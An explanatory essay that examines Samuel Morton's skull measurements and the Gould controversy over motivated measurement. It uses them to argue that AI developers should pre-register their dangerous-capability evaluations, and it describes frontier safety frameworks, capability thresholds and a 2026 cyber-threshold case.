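# Samuel Morton's skull measurements and the case for pre-registering AI developers' dangerous-capability evaluations

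## Morton's skull collection and today's tests for dangerous AI capabilities

Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician and naturalist, measured the volume of hundreds of human skulls in the 1830s and 1840s and used the results to rank human races. Scholars still dispute whether his beliefs about race distorted the work and, if so, at what stage. The dispute is part of a wider subject, motivated measurement, in which a conclusion that investigators already hold or want shapes their choices, knowingly or not.

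Companies that build advanced AI models may face a version of the same problem. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The company that runs the tests often also chooses them and interprets the scores, and it has a commercial reason to hope for reassuring results. One possible remedy is pre-registration, which means depositing a dated plan of the test, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before anyone sees the results. How much that would help depends on which stage of a measurement is biased by the hoped-for conclusion. Morton left enough skulls, tables and handwritten notes for later researchers to look for where this might have happened in his work.

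### Morton, the skulls and the origin of races

The Penn Museum's bibliography of Morton's work lists publications on fossils, minerals and tuberculosis as well as race. He was president of Philadelphia's Academy of Natural Sciences when he died, but he was famous for his skull collection. *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) reports that it held nearly 1,000 skulls from around the world.

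Morton got his skulls through correspondents and colleagues. Mitchell (2018), who studied Morton's surviving notes in *The fault in his seeds*, writes that his central position at the Academy made the collection possible. A Dr Robert McDowell sent at least four skulls from Liberia, and another came from the Philadelphia physician Thomas Dent Mütter. Morton only borrowed some of the skulls he measured. George Combe, a Scottish phrenologist who judged character from the shape of the head, toured the United States with a set of skulls between 1838 and 1840. From this set, Morton borrowed and measured a Swiss skull, a Lowland Scot's and four "Esquimaux" skulls. The collection that survives in Philadelphia therefore does not exactly match the skulls Morton used for his first averages.

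The measurement Morton cared about most was cranial capacity, the volume of the braincase, which stood in for brain size. He filled each braincase with white pepper seed, poured the seed out and measured its volume in cubic inches. He later switched to lead shot because he found that seed gave inconsistent readings.

A dispute about human origins lay behind Morton's measurements. Monogenists held that all humans were one species with a single origin, while polygenists held that the races had separate origins, and some counted them as separate species. Before Darwin, naturalists debated whether God had created humans once or several times. The dispute also mattered politically, because defenders of slavery or colonial rule could use the claim of separate origins to deny that Black and white people were kin.

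Polygenists came to use Morton's numbers, though his own first statement was cautious. According to *Samuel George Morton, George Combe*, in the online anthology Theories of Race, Morton did not challenge the Book of Genesis in 1839 but argued that "each Race was adapted from the beginning to its peculiar local destination". On this view, God had made the races different, rather than climate or diet. In his last years Morton wrote about the mixing of races, which he likened to the crossing of animal species.

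His position on slavery itself is less clear. Theories of Race presents Morton as an opponent of slavery who said little against its supporters. In an 1843 letter he praised the "triumphant manner" in which the Southern physician Josiah Nott had argued for white supremacy and polygenism. Nott's later co-author George Gliddon passed copies of *Crania Americana*, Morton's 1839 book on skulls, to Southern friends, who took it as a scientific justification of slavery. Mitchell points out that on the final page of a book about ancient Egypt, Morton added that Black people had held the same social position there as in his own day, "that of servants and slaves". The abolitionist Frederick Douglass attacked the work in print. Much of the contemporary writing for or against Morton also argued for or against slavery, and the Penn Museum warns that many of his eulogists reported only what suited their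 own views.

There is less doubt about Morton's opinion of the races. In the essay that opens *Crania Americana*, he credited the "Caucasian race" with "the facility with which it attains the highest intellectual endowments" and called Native Americans "averse to cultivation". He may not have thought that skull volume explained such differences. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he equated capacity with intelligence, and the book's boldest statement of that idea comes from Combe, who wrote an appendix. Mitchell observes, however, that Morton's estimates of the races' mental abilities match the order of their skull sizes fairly closely. So whatever Morton thought about the link between skull size and intelligence, he held a view of the races that his measurements could be used to support.

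### The published averages

Morton published his measurements in three works. *Crania Americana* (1839), which included 78 lithographs, dealt mainly with the peoples of the Americas but also compared five races, a division Morton took from the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach. *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844) extended the argument to ancient Egypt, where Morton claimed the same racial differences already existed. The third edition of the *Catalogue of Skulls of Man and the Inferior Animals* (1849) listed the capacity of every skull Morton had measured with shot. The table gives the 1839 and 1849 averages in cubic inches, and the number of skulls used for each 1839 average.

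| Morton's group | Skulls, 1839 | Average, 1839 (seed) | Average, 1849 (shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caucasian" | 52 | 87 | 92 |
| "Mongolian" | 10 | 83 | between 79 and 83 |
| "Malay" | 18 | 81 | 85 |
| "American" | 147 | 80 | 79 |
| "Ethiopian" (in 1849, "Negro Group") | 29 | 78 | 83 |

The printer had set the figure for "Americans" as 82, and Morton corrected it to 80 by hand in printed copies. "Caucasians" ranked first in both 1839 and 1849, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures grew from 9 cubic inches to 13. The other groups changed order, with "Ethiopians" last in 1839, "Americans" last in 1849, and the "Mongolian" group falling from second place to fourth.

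These categories are Morton's, and modern biologists do not share them. Human variation is largely continuous, and most of it lies within populations. Lewis and colleagues add that average cranial capacity seems to follow climate, so the averages of Native American groups, who lived at every latitude from the Arctic southwards, cover the full range on their own. Cranial capacity is also not a measure of intelligence.

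In 1978 the palaeontologist and historian of science Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Science* that Morton had unconsciously skewed his data towards a racial ranking he already believed in. Gould alleged errors in Morton's choice of samples and in his arithmetic. He also suspected the measuring itself, because when Morton switched from seed to lead shot, his measurements seemed to change more for African skulls than for "Caucasian" ones. Researchers who have since remeasured the skulls or studied Morton's notes dispute much of Gould's argument, and others have defended parts of it.

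### How a developer decides whether a model is dangerous

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which model abilities would worry the company, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some of their content has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of one such framework, names New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as further laws that built on these documents.

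A framework starts from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. To set one, a company works out a threat model, a plausible way an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, and asks what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of danger without ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model.

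Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, has levels for misuse by people, for AI that speeds up machine-learning research, and for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, lists four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, and AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside its own plans, and does not promise to meet the recommendations unilaterally.

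Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, concerns help that lets a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. No single test can settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, Anthropic tested how well novices performed with the model's help, how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. Each test provides a different kind of evidence about the threshold, and the three results may not agree.

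A low score can also mean that the testers did not put enough effort into elicitation, which is bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include an intention to avoid underestimating the model in testing. A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its users think it measures. For example, a model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a beginner at the bench, or the reverse.

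Somebody must then judge whether the model has reached the threshold. A finding that it has not is called a rule-out. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it themselves. A trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other times. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out one of its research thresholds, as then defined, for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote in the same notice that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

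OpenAI went through this whole sequence with a model named Astra in the summer of 2026. A model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, after expert assessments and several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It moved work on the model into isolated environments, added monitoring, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new security rules. After further tests, OpenAI said on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.

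Two days later it released the model. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for releasing a model that reaches a threshold, but reaching one does not by itself forbid a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Developers usually publish such information at release in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. By the time of the release, OpenAI had also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

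In the Astra case, the company reported a result that halted some of its own work, which it probably would not have done if it only ever found what suited it. But "cannot rule out" is a judgement, and other people looking at the same preliminary scores might have waited for more evidence or spoken sooner. It is also unclear which answer a developer wants, since a rule-out is cheaper but a reputation for building the most powerful model is also useful.

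### Analytic flexibility and a plan fixed in advance

Morton had to make many small decisions that no rule settled, and so does a modern testing team. This freedom to choose among several defensible ways of collecting, excluding, averaging or interpreting data is called analytic flexibility. A craniologist may count a borrowed skull or leave it out. An AI evaluator may give a model one attempt at a task or a hundred, and may discard a run because the software crashed. Each choice can be reasonable, but an investigator who has already seen the results may favor one because of the result it produces, without noticing the bias.

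Pre-registration is meant to limit this freedom. Before testing starts, the developer deposits a dated plan that names the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. Anyone who compares the plan with the report can then see any departure from it. The developer can still depart from the plan, but has to explain why.

Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that such a plan is possible yet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, because AI is developing too fast. Anthropic prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is under control, backed by whatever evidence the argument needs. It concedes that, as a result, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The objection has force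 against a plan written years ahead for models nobody has built, but much less against one written the week before a particular test of a particular model, when the testers presumably know what they will run.

Morton's work and a capability evaluation go through comparable stages. Both start with an instrument, which for Morton was seed or shot and for a developer is a set of tasks with the prompting and tools around them. The instrument is used on a sample of skulls, or of tasks and attempts. The results are then summarized in an average or some other figure, from which the investigator infers a claim about human origins, or about danger. Whether a wanted conclusion can influence the work, and whether a plan fixed in advance would prevent that, may differ from stage to stage. A plan can specify which average the investigator will report, but it cannot ensure that seed is packed equally firmly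 into every skull, and it could not have made the volume of a braincase a measure of the mind.

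## Did Morton measure some skulls more generously than others?

Gould suspected that Morton's beliefs about race affected how he measured the skulls, and that he packed seed tightly into the skulls of white people and loosely into those of Black people without noticing. Mitchell calls this perhaps the strongest of Gould's arguments. Most of the seed readings are lost, so it is hard to check, and some of the best-known attempts to do so tested something else.

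### Filling a skull with seed or shot

The braincase is an irregular cavity with several holes, the largest being the foramen magnum, where the spinal cord enters. Water would give the best measurement but runs out through the holes, so nineteenth-century anatomists filled the braincase with grains instead. Morton's friend J. S. Phillips worked out the seed method that Morton adopted. Morton later remembered the grains as mustard seed, but Mitchell reports that some skulls still had white peppercorns lodged in them.

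Grains leave gaps, and shaking or pressing closes some of them. The reading is therefore right only if the grains sit as tightly in the measuring vessel as they did in the skull:

*reading = true volume × (tightness of packing in the skull ÷ tightness of packing in the measure)*

The person packing a skull decides how hard to shake it and when it is full. If they pack an 80-cubic-inch skull 4% more loosely than the measuring container, the skull will seem to hold about 77 cubic inches.

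The American anatomist Jeffries Wyman, in *Observations on Crania* (1868), showed how much packing could matter. He measured one skull eight times with each of seven fillings. Each time he shook and pressed the filling into the skull until no more would go in, then poured it at a steady rate into a measure without packing it down. The average volume ran from 1,193 cubic centimetres with peas to 1,313 with fine sand, a difference of about 7 cubic inches. The eight readings differed by at most 5 cubic centimetres with shot, 8 with peas, 15 with flaxseed and 60 with fine sand. Smooth round grains settle into much the same arrangement however they fall, while small or irregular ones leave gaps that shaking can close. A litre of peas shrank by 1% when shaken, and a litre of coarse sand by 15%. Wyman exaggerated the problem on purpose, since in practice anyone would shake the measure as well as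 the skull.

Morton had chosen pepper seed for its "spherical form, its hardness, and the equal size of its grains", as Wyman quotes him. *Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) attributes his inconsistent readings to the seed, which was light, variable in size and easily compressed. In the spring of 1841 Morton began again with lead shot an eighth of an inch across. He wrote in the 1849 *Catalogue of Skulls of Man and the Inferior Animals* that a skull of 100 cubic inches would not vary by a single cubic inch however often one measured it "with reasonable care" using shot. Wyman's results make this believable, because his eight readings with shot all fell within about a third of a cubic inch of one another.

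Measurements made with shot can still be wrong by a constant amount. The nineteenth-century *Report on the Human Crania* describes a method in which the measurer rammed shot into the skull but poured it loosely into the measuring container, so that every skull seemed larger than it was. This kind of error shifts every group in roughly the same way, so it does little harm to a comparison between them. Gould suspected an error that varied with the race of the skull.

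An assistant had helped Morton with the seed measurements, but Morton found errors in that work, and when he switched to shot in 1841 he made all the measurements himself. Mitchell thinks the assistant was probably Phillips. A difference between a skull's seed and shot readings may therefore come from the material, the person or both, and any bias in the seed readings may be partly the assistant's.

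### What Gould inferred from the change of method

Gould's argument depends on the seed-to-shot change, the difference between Morton's earlier reading with seed and his later one with shot. Random errors in the seed readings would mostly cancel out in an average, and a constant error would make every group's average shift by about the same amount when Morton changed to shot. But Gould calculated that the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American average by 2.2 and the "Caucasian" average by 1.8.

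Gould thought the obvious explanation was that somebody had under-filled the African skulls. He imagined Morton picking up a large African skull, filling it lightly with seed and giving it "a few desultory shakes", then taking a small "Caucasian" one, shaking it hard and pushing at the foramen magnum with his thumb. This would produce Gould's figures only if the seed sat some 4 or 5% more loosely in the African skulls than in the others. Gould found no sign of fraud and praised Morton for publishing his data. He presented the scene with the thumb only as plausible, but Lewis and colleagues complain that later writers have generally cited it as a demonstrated fact.

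Even if Gould was right, uneven packing would explain only part of Morton's ranking. Adding Gould's changes to the 1839 averages gives 88.8 cubic inches for "Caucasians" and 83.4 for Africans, which narrows the gap from 9 to 5.4.

The weak point is how Gould calculated two of his three figures. For Native Americans he could compare individual skulls, because *Crania Americana* listed a seed reading for each of the 147 and Morton later measured 111 of them again with shot. For the other groups the book gave only the average, the largest and the smallest readings. Gould therefore used the acquisition information in the 1849 *Catalogue* to work out which skulls Morton had owned in 1839. Mitchell reports that Gould could identify only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of about 50 "Caucasian" ones, and that even these lists probably contain mistakes. Gould then compared the shot average of the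 skulls he had identified with the seed average of the whole 1839 group.

The 5.4 figure is thus the difference between the averages of two different sets of skulls. Part of it may come from how Morton filled the 18 skulls and part from the size of the other 11. Gould recognized this problem and knew that Morton had borrowed skulls from friends, but he argued that the missing skulls would have to be implausibly small to explain most of the discrepancy.

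### Remeasuring the skulls

Gould never handled the collection. John Michael, who began the work as a student, remeasured some of the skulls and reported in 1988 that Morton's shot figures were broadly accurate. Lewis and colleagues, a group of anthropologists, thought his study too flawed to be informative. In 2011 they published a larger one, for which they remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published. According to an editorial in *Nature*, they took care not to know which population each skull came from, a good precaution against the kind of bias Gould had in mind.

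Their method gave results that differed from Morton's by about 4% on average. After adjusting for this, they counted a skull as mismeasured if Morton's figure still differed from theirs by more than 5.5%. Seven skulls, or 2%, met this definition. Morton's figure was too high for an Egyptian Copt he had classed as "Negro" (by 12%), a Seminole (by 9%) and a native African (by 7%). It was 6% to 11% too low for two Aymara skulls, an Arickaree and a Chetimaches.

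Two of the three overestimates therefore favoured people whom Morton ranked low. All four underestimates were of Native American skulls, which made up 338 of the 623 skulls in Morton's 1849 table. If the remeasured skulls had a similar mix, all four would be Native American by chance about one time in twelve. Lewis and colleagues also tested whether Morton's overestimates or underestimates clustered by population. The only significant pattern they found was an excess of overestimated Egyptian skulls. Morton considered those skulls clearly "Negro", so the pattern ran against the bias Gould had alleged. They concluded that their results "falsify the claim that Morton physically mismeasured crania" because of his prior beliefs.

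Weisberg, a philosopher, and Paul, a political scientist, replied that this could not follow. The new measurements tested Morton's shot readings, which Gould had accepted. He had called them "objective, accurate, and repeatable", and his whole argument depended on them because it used shot as the standard for judging seed. Weisberg had already argued in *Remeasuring man* (2014) that Gould's evidence of mismeasurement had not been refuted. *PLOS Biology*, which published both the 2011 paper and the reply, invited Lewis and colleagues to respond. They declined, saying that their original paper covered the issues well.

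The reply is logically sound, because confirming the shot readings confirms one of Gould's premises. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015), in *Gould on Morton, Redux*, go further and call the remeasurement "completely pointless" as a test of what Gould had published, worth a short footnote at most. That seems too harsh. Gould had taken the accuracy of the shot readings on trust, and if they had also been biased, the case against Morton would have been much stronger. The result also matters for motivated measurement in general. Morton held the same opinions in 1849 as in 1839, and probably more strongly, yet he produced accurate figures for every group when he used a filling that left him little room for error.

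Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the changes from seed to shot varied widely around Gould's average of 2.2 cubic inches for Native Americans. One Peruvian skull gained 12 cubic inches when Morton switched to shot, another lost 5.5, and the largest loss in the group was 10. They saw no pattern in this and preferred Morton's own explanation, that the seed readings contained mistakes, some of them the assistant's. The scatter does show that the seed work was careless. But a careless measurer can also be biased, and scatter within one group doesn't show whether another group was treated differently. Gould had anticipated the point when he wrote that larger errors increase the spread of readings but need not move their average.

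### Whether chance could produce the African figure

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how often ordinary seed errors would produce a change as large as the one Gould had calculated for Africans. They took the Native American skulls that Morton had measured both ways, drew random sets of 18, and averaged the change in each set. The average exceeded 5 cubic inches in far less than 1% of the sets.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. The changes for single Native American skulls have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2.8 cubic inches. The average of 18 such changes should therefore have a standard deviation of 2.8 divided by the square root of 18, or about 0.7. An average change of 5 cubic inches is four of these standard deviations above the group's typical change of 2.2.

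This rebuts one defence of Morton, that the difference was luck because seed was erratic and the African sample was small. The more serious objection to Gould remains. He had shot readings for 18 African skulls but only a seed average for all 29, whereas the simulation has both seed and shot readings for the same 18. It shows that a change of 5.4 in one set of skulls would be remarkable, but nobody knows that such a change occurred. Kaplan and colleagues say that they cannot rigorously test for some combination of chance and an unlucky selection of skulls, and claim only that bias in the seed readings remains possible.

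Using Native American skulls as the yardstick adds another uncertainty, because Gould wrote that Morton had hired help for that group in particular. If so, the typical change of 2.2 partly reflects the assistant's way of filling a skull, and Morton's own typical change may have been different. Michael also told Kaplan and colleagues that no one had tested whether seed is easier than shot to manipulate unconsciously. Wyman's table makes it likely that some fillings are easier to manipulate this way than others, but he did not try pepper seed and had no reason to favour one reading over another. A test would need only a few skulls, a bag of peppercorns and some volunteers whom the experimenter had led to expect different volumes.

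### The seed readings in Morton's own catalogue

Until 2018, no seed readings were available for individual skulls outside the Native American group. Mitchell then published a set that Morton had written in ink next to the printed entries in his own copy of the 1840 *Catalogue*. The set has at least 51 readings, including 5 for African skulls and 24 for "Caucasian" ones.

Morton did not label the numbers as seed readings, so Mitchell had to show that they were. The copy bears Morton's signature and the date 1840, and he did not start using shot until the following spring. The handwritten figures differ, often by a lot, from the shot figures he later printed for the same skulls. They also include two skulls that Morton had borrowed from Combe for the 1839 book. Together, this evidence is convincing. On the cover of the same copy, Morton pencilled 20 further readings that match his later shot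 figures, which look like his first trials of the new method.

Mitchell could compare the seed reading with a later shot reading for 42 of the skulls. The table shows the results alongside Gould's estimates, in cubic inches. It includes the 111 Native American skulls for which Morton had published both figures.

| Morton's group | Gould's estimate of the change | Average change, same skulls | Smallest and largest change | Skulls compared | Skulls in the 1839 average |
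|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African ("Ethiopian") | 5.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 and 4 | 5 | 29 |
| "Caucasian" | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 and 6.5 | 22 | 52 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | −10 and 12 | 111 | 147 |
| "Malay" | none | 4.3 | 1.5 and 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Mongolian" | none | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 10 |

Seed understated the "Caucasian" skulls by more than the African ones, which is the opposite of what Gould reported and suspected. None of the five African skulls changed by as much as 5.4. But five is a very small sample, and it isn't random, because it includes only the skulls whose readings Morton happened to copy into this book, on a page that has survived.

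The "Caucasian" row may be more informative, because it lets us check Gould's method. He estimated a change of 1.8 cubic inches by comparing the average for one set of skulls with the average for another. The 22 direct comparisons give 3.4, nearly twice as much. The two sets of "Caucasian" skulls are probably not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a mismatch between samples could make Gould's estimates wrong by a cubic inch or two, even where nobody alleges that Morton packed too lightly.

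Mitchell tested whether the average change differed between the five groups by more than chance would explain. Only the "Malay" group stood out, and that difference was no longer significant when he removed one skull, number 572, which had a change of 13 cubic inches. Without it, the "Malay" average falls to about 3.6, close to the "Caucasian" figure. A jump of 13 looks like a recording error or a badly filled skull, so leaving it out is reasonable. It is also an example of analytic flexibility, since the Native American figures include changes of 12 and −10 that are almost as odd. Mitchell gives the result both with and without the skull, which is the best approach for someone who already has the data. Removing the skull does not affect the question about African skulls.

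He concludes that the errors in the seed readings were large but probably random. He allows that Gould's claim "may yet stand", because most of the seed readings for most groups are still missing, including 24 of the 29 for Africans.

The five surviving readings do make the claim harder to maintain. If these five skulls were among the 18 Gould identified, and those 18 changed by 5.4 on average, then the other 13 must have changed by about 6.7 on average, because the five changed by only 1.9. That is well above the largest change among the five. It could have happened if, for instance, the assistant filled some of the skulls and Morton filled the rest. But in Gould's scenario, a steady prejudice led Morton to under-fill African skulls habitually, and the five readings show no sign of that.

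### The eleven African skulls nobody can identify

If Morton did not under-fill the African skulls, the 11 that Gould could not identify must have been small enough to account for the discrepancy. All 29 skulls averaged 78 cubic inches with seed, for a total of 2,262. The 18 that Morton measured again averaged about 83.4 with shot. If the true difference between seed and shot was 2.2 cubic inches, as for the Native American skulls, those 18 would have averaged 81.2 with seed and totalled about 1,462. That leaves 800 cubic inches for the other 11, or about 73 each with seed and 75 with shot.

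Morton's *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* (1849) gives shot figures for 62 native African skulls, which range from 65 to 99 cubic inches and average 83. That range suggests a standard deviation of around 7 cubic inches. Single skulls of 75 were therefore not unusual, but 11 skulls drawn at random from such a population would average as low as 75 less than once in a thousand tries. As far as random draws go, Gould was right that the African skulls were implausibly small.

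However, the result depends heavily on the assumed difference between seed and shot. If seed understated African skulls by 3.4 cubic inches, as it did the 22 "Caucasian" skulls in Mitchell's table, the missing 11 need only have averaged about 75 with seed, or 78 with shot. A random draw would give an average that low about one time in a hundred, which is unlikely but no longer absurd. If the difference was 1.9, as Mitchell found for the five African skulls, the required average drops to about 74 with shot.

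Borrowed skulls are not a random sample either. Mitchell suggests that many of the missing skulls, from all groups, came from Philadelphia physicians, their College and the city's phrenological society, all of which had skulls Morton could easily get to. Such a set could easily contain more women than men, and women's skulls are smaller on average. It could also contain several people from one small-headed population. Morton's 1849 "Negro Group" included three skulls labelled "Hottentot" and eight labelled Australian, and both sets averaged exactly 75. There is no evidence that skulls like these were among the missing 11, but they show how much a few skulls from one place can shift the average of a small sample. Gould's list of 18 may also contain errors, which would change the figure of 83.4 and therefore the required average.

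Mitchell thinks a difference between the samples is the more likely explanation, and on balance the evidence favours his view. The borrowing is documented, at least for some groups, while the light packing of African skulls is a conjecture that the five surviving readings do not support. But he cannot say which African skulls Morton borrowed or how big they were, so his explanation also depends on skulls that nobody has checked. If the borrowed skulls were rather small and Morton packed some of the others rather lightly, the two effects together could have produced the 5.4.

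More seed readings would settle most of this, and some may once have been in the book Mitchell studied. Red wax stains on its pages show where Morton had attached slips of paper that are now missing. The four skulls from Liberia are among those that have a printed entry but no seed reading beside it. Readings for even ten more African skulls would mostly undermine Gould's inference if they showed changes of around 2 cubic inches, and would support it again if the changes were 6 or 7.

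No direct evidence so far supports the charge that Morton under-filled African skulls in the 1830s, but the records that could rule it out are missing. His shot measurements from the 1840s are much less doubtful. Both sides of the dispute accept them, and two separate remeasurements support them. Morton based his 1849 table on these measurements, so any bias in the table must come from which skulls he had and how he combined them.

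## Which skulls were counted, and how they were averaged

Gould spent several weeks in the summer of 1977 reworking Morton's figures. He concluded that Morton's summaries were "a patchwork of fudging and finagling", though not deliberate fraud, in a passage of *The Mismeasure of Man* that *The "Gould versus Morton" Debate* (2011) reproduces. Apart from the seed readings, Gould objected to which skulls Morton had counted and how Morton had averaged them. Those decisions are easier to check than the packing of seed, because the 1849 *Catalogue* gives the reading for each skull.

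### One collection, several averages

A straight mean is the total of all the capacities divided by the number of skulls, so every skull counts equally. A grouped mean gives each population equal weight by averaging the skulls within each population first and then averaging the results.

There are sensible reasons for different ways of averaging skulls, but the results can differ. Suppose a collector has eight skulls from a hill people, averaging 76 cubic inches, and two from a coastal people, averaging 86. The straight mean of all ten skulls is 78, while the grouped mean, which averages the two population averages, is 81. A friend then sends a single skull from an island, measuring 72. The straight mean hardly changes (77.5), but the grouped mean drops to 78 because one skull now counts for a third of it. If the collector objects to this and requires at least two skulls from each population,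 the grouped mean goes back to 81.

The same thing happens with the table Morton presented in October 1849, which sorts 623 skulls into 20 lines. The last two columns below come from the averages he printed for each line. He rounded those to whole numbers, so the results could be off by up to half a cubic inch.

| Morton's group, 1849 | Skulls | Morton's printed average | Every skull equal | Every line equal |
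|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Caucasian" | 171 | 92 ("Teutonic" skulls only) | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| "Malay" | 23 | 85 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| "Negro Group" | 85 | 83 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| "Mongolian" | 6 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| "American" | 338 | 79 | 79.5 | 79.3 |

"Malay" skulls have the highest average if each skull counts equally, but "Caucasian" skulls do if each line of the table counts equally. Depending on the method, the "Negro Group" averages either two cubic inches more than the "American" group or about the same. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 6 or 8 cubic inches, compared with 13 in Morton's printed figures.

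Most of that shrinkage comes from the 92. It is the average for 30 German, English and Anglo-American skulls, which Morton called the "Teutonic Family", rather than for all his "Caucasian" skulls. It is also an average of the group averages, and the 30 skulls averaged individually give 91. The 83 for the "Negro Group" matches only the African and American-born skulls, without the "Hottentots" and Australians, who averaged 75.

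### Hindus out, Peruvians in

Morton gave no overall "Caucasian" average because, he explained, Hindus, ancient Egyptians and Fellahs (Egyptian peasants) had small skulls and greatly outnumbered the European families. These three groups made up 104 of the 171 skulls and averaged 80 cubic inches. This is a good reason to distrust a straight mean, but Morton still gave an average for the "American" group, in which Peruvians made up 155 of the 338 skulls and averaged 75 cubic inches.

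Weisberg objects that Morton widened the difference between the groups by including small-headed Peruvians in the "American" average while leaving small-headed Hindus out of the "Caucasian" one. Kaplan and colleagues, who strongly criticize Gould elsewhere, think this complaint "surely justified". Morton did limit the Peruvians' influence by averaging the "American" group from three lines (Peruvians, Mexicans and "Barbarous Tribes"), each with a third of the weight. But he could have averaged the "Caucasian" lines the same way, which would have given about 86.

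Morton guessed what a fair comparison would show. He wrote that if both groups included small-headed peoples in the same proportion, the "Caucasian" average would probably fall to about 87 cubic inches and the "Negro" average to 78 at most, "perhaps even to 75". He said this would "confirmatively establish" a difference of at least nine cubic inches.

He gave no working, and his table does not support the guess. Without the Hindus, Egyptians and Fellahs, the "Caucasian" skulls average 88.7. Without the "Hottentots" and Australians, the "Negro Group" averages 82.8. If *s* is the share of small-headed people, the same in both groups, the difference is

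*(88.7 − 8.7s) − (82.8 − 7.8s) = 5.9 − 0.9s*

which lies between 5 and 6 cubic inches whatever the share. Counting every line equally brings it to 7.6, still short of nine. And the "Negro" average could fall to 75 only if the "Hottentots" and Australians were the whole group.

But 87 and 78 are exactly the averages Morton had published in 1839. He never did the proper calculation. He seems to have expected it to give the numbers he already had, and to have counted that expectation as confirmation. This is the best evidence of motivated measurement in the 1849 averages.

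### The Native American average

Gould's best-known recalculation is of the Native American skulls. He objected that in 1839 Morton had taken a straight mean of all the skulls instead of averaging the means for each people, so a large sample from a small-headed people could lower the overall figure. Lewis and colleagues tried both methods on the 1839 readings and found almost no difference. The averages below, in cubic inches, are from Lewis and colleagues, Morton and Gould.

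| Year | Rule | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Straight mean of all skulls | 80.2 |
| 1839 | Grouped mean of all populations | 79.9 |
| 1839 | Gould: grouped mean, populations of four or more skulls | 83.8 |
| 1849 | Morton: mean of three large subgroups | 79 |
| 1849 | Gould: populations of four or more, only skulls also measured with seed | 86 |
| 1849 | The same, without the seed restriction | about 83 |

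So the minimum of four skulls, together with some mistakes in applying it, raised Gould's 1839 figure, and the grouped mean did not. Gould left out 34 of the 144 skulls that Lewis and colleagues count for that year (Mitchell counts 147). A minimum is reasonable in a grouped mean, for the same reason that the collector distrusted the single island skull, but nothing in the data makes four a better minimum than three or five. Gould also dropped six small skulls that he should have kept under his own rule. He omitted the Eastern Lenapé, and his averages for the Iroquois and the Seminole-Muskogee were too high because he had put the wrong skulls in those samples.

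Any such rule also depends on what counts as a population. In the preface to *Crania Americana*, Morton promised drawings of skulls from "more than forty Indian nations". Lewis and colleagues divide his Native American sample into about 28 peoples. In the 1849 *Catalogue*, Morton listed more than sixty, fewer than twenty of which had four skulls or more. That list includes two Iroquois skulls, three Mohawk, one Cayuga and one Oneida, although the Mohawk, Cayuga and Oneida nations all belonged to the Iroquois confederacy. If an analyst counts the four entries separately, each falls below Gould's minimum and is excluded. Combined, they form a population of seven skulls that carries the same weight in the average as all the Peruvians. Gould put the Iroquois average at 91.5, so including them or not affects the overall average.

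For 1849 Gould added a second restriction, counting only the Native American skulls that Morton had also measured with seed. He did not restrict the other races in this way, and Lewis and colleagues call the rule "entirely arbitrary", though he may have wanted to compare the same skulls in both years. Without the rule, his Native American average falls from 86 to about 83.

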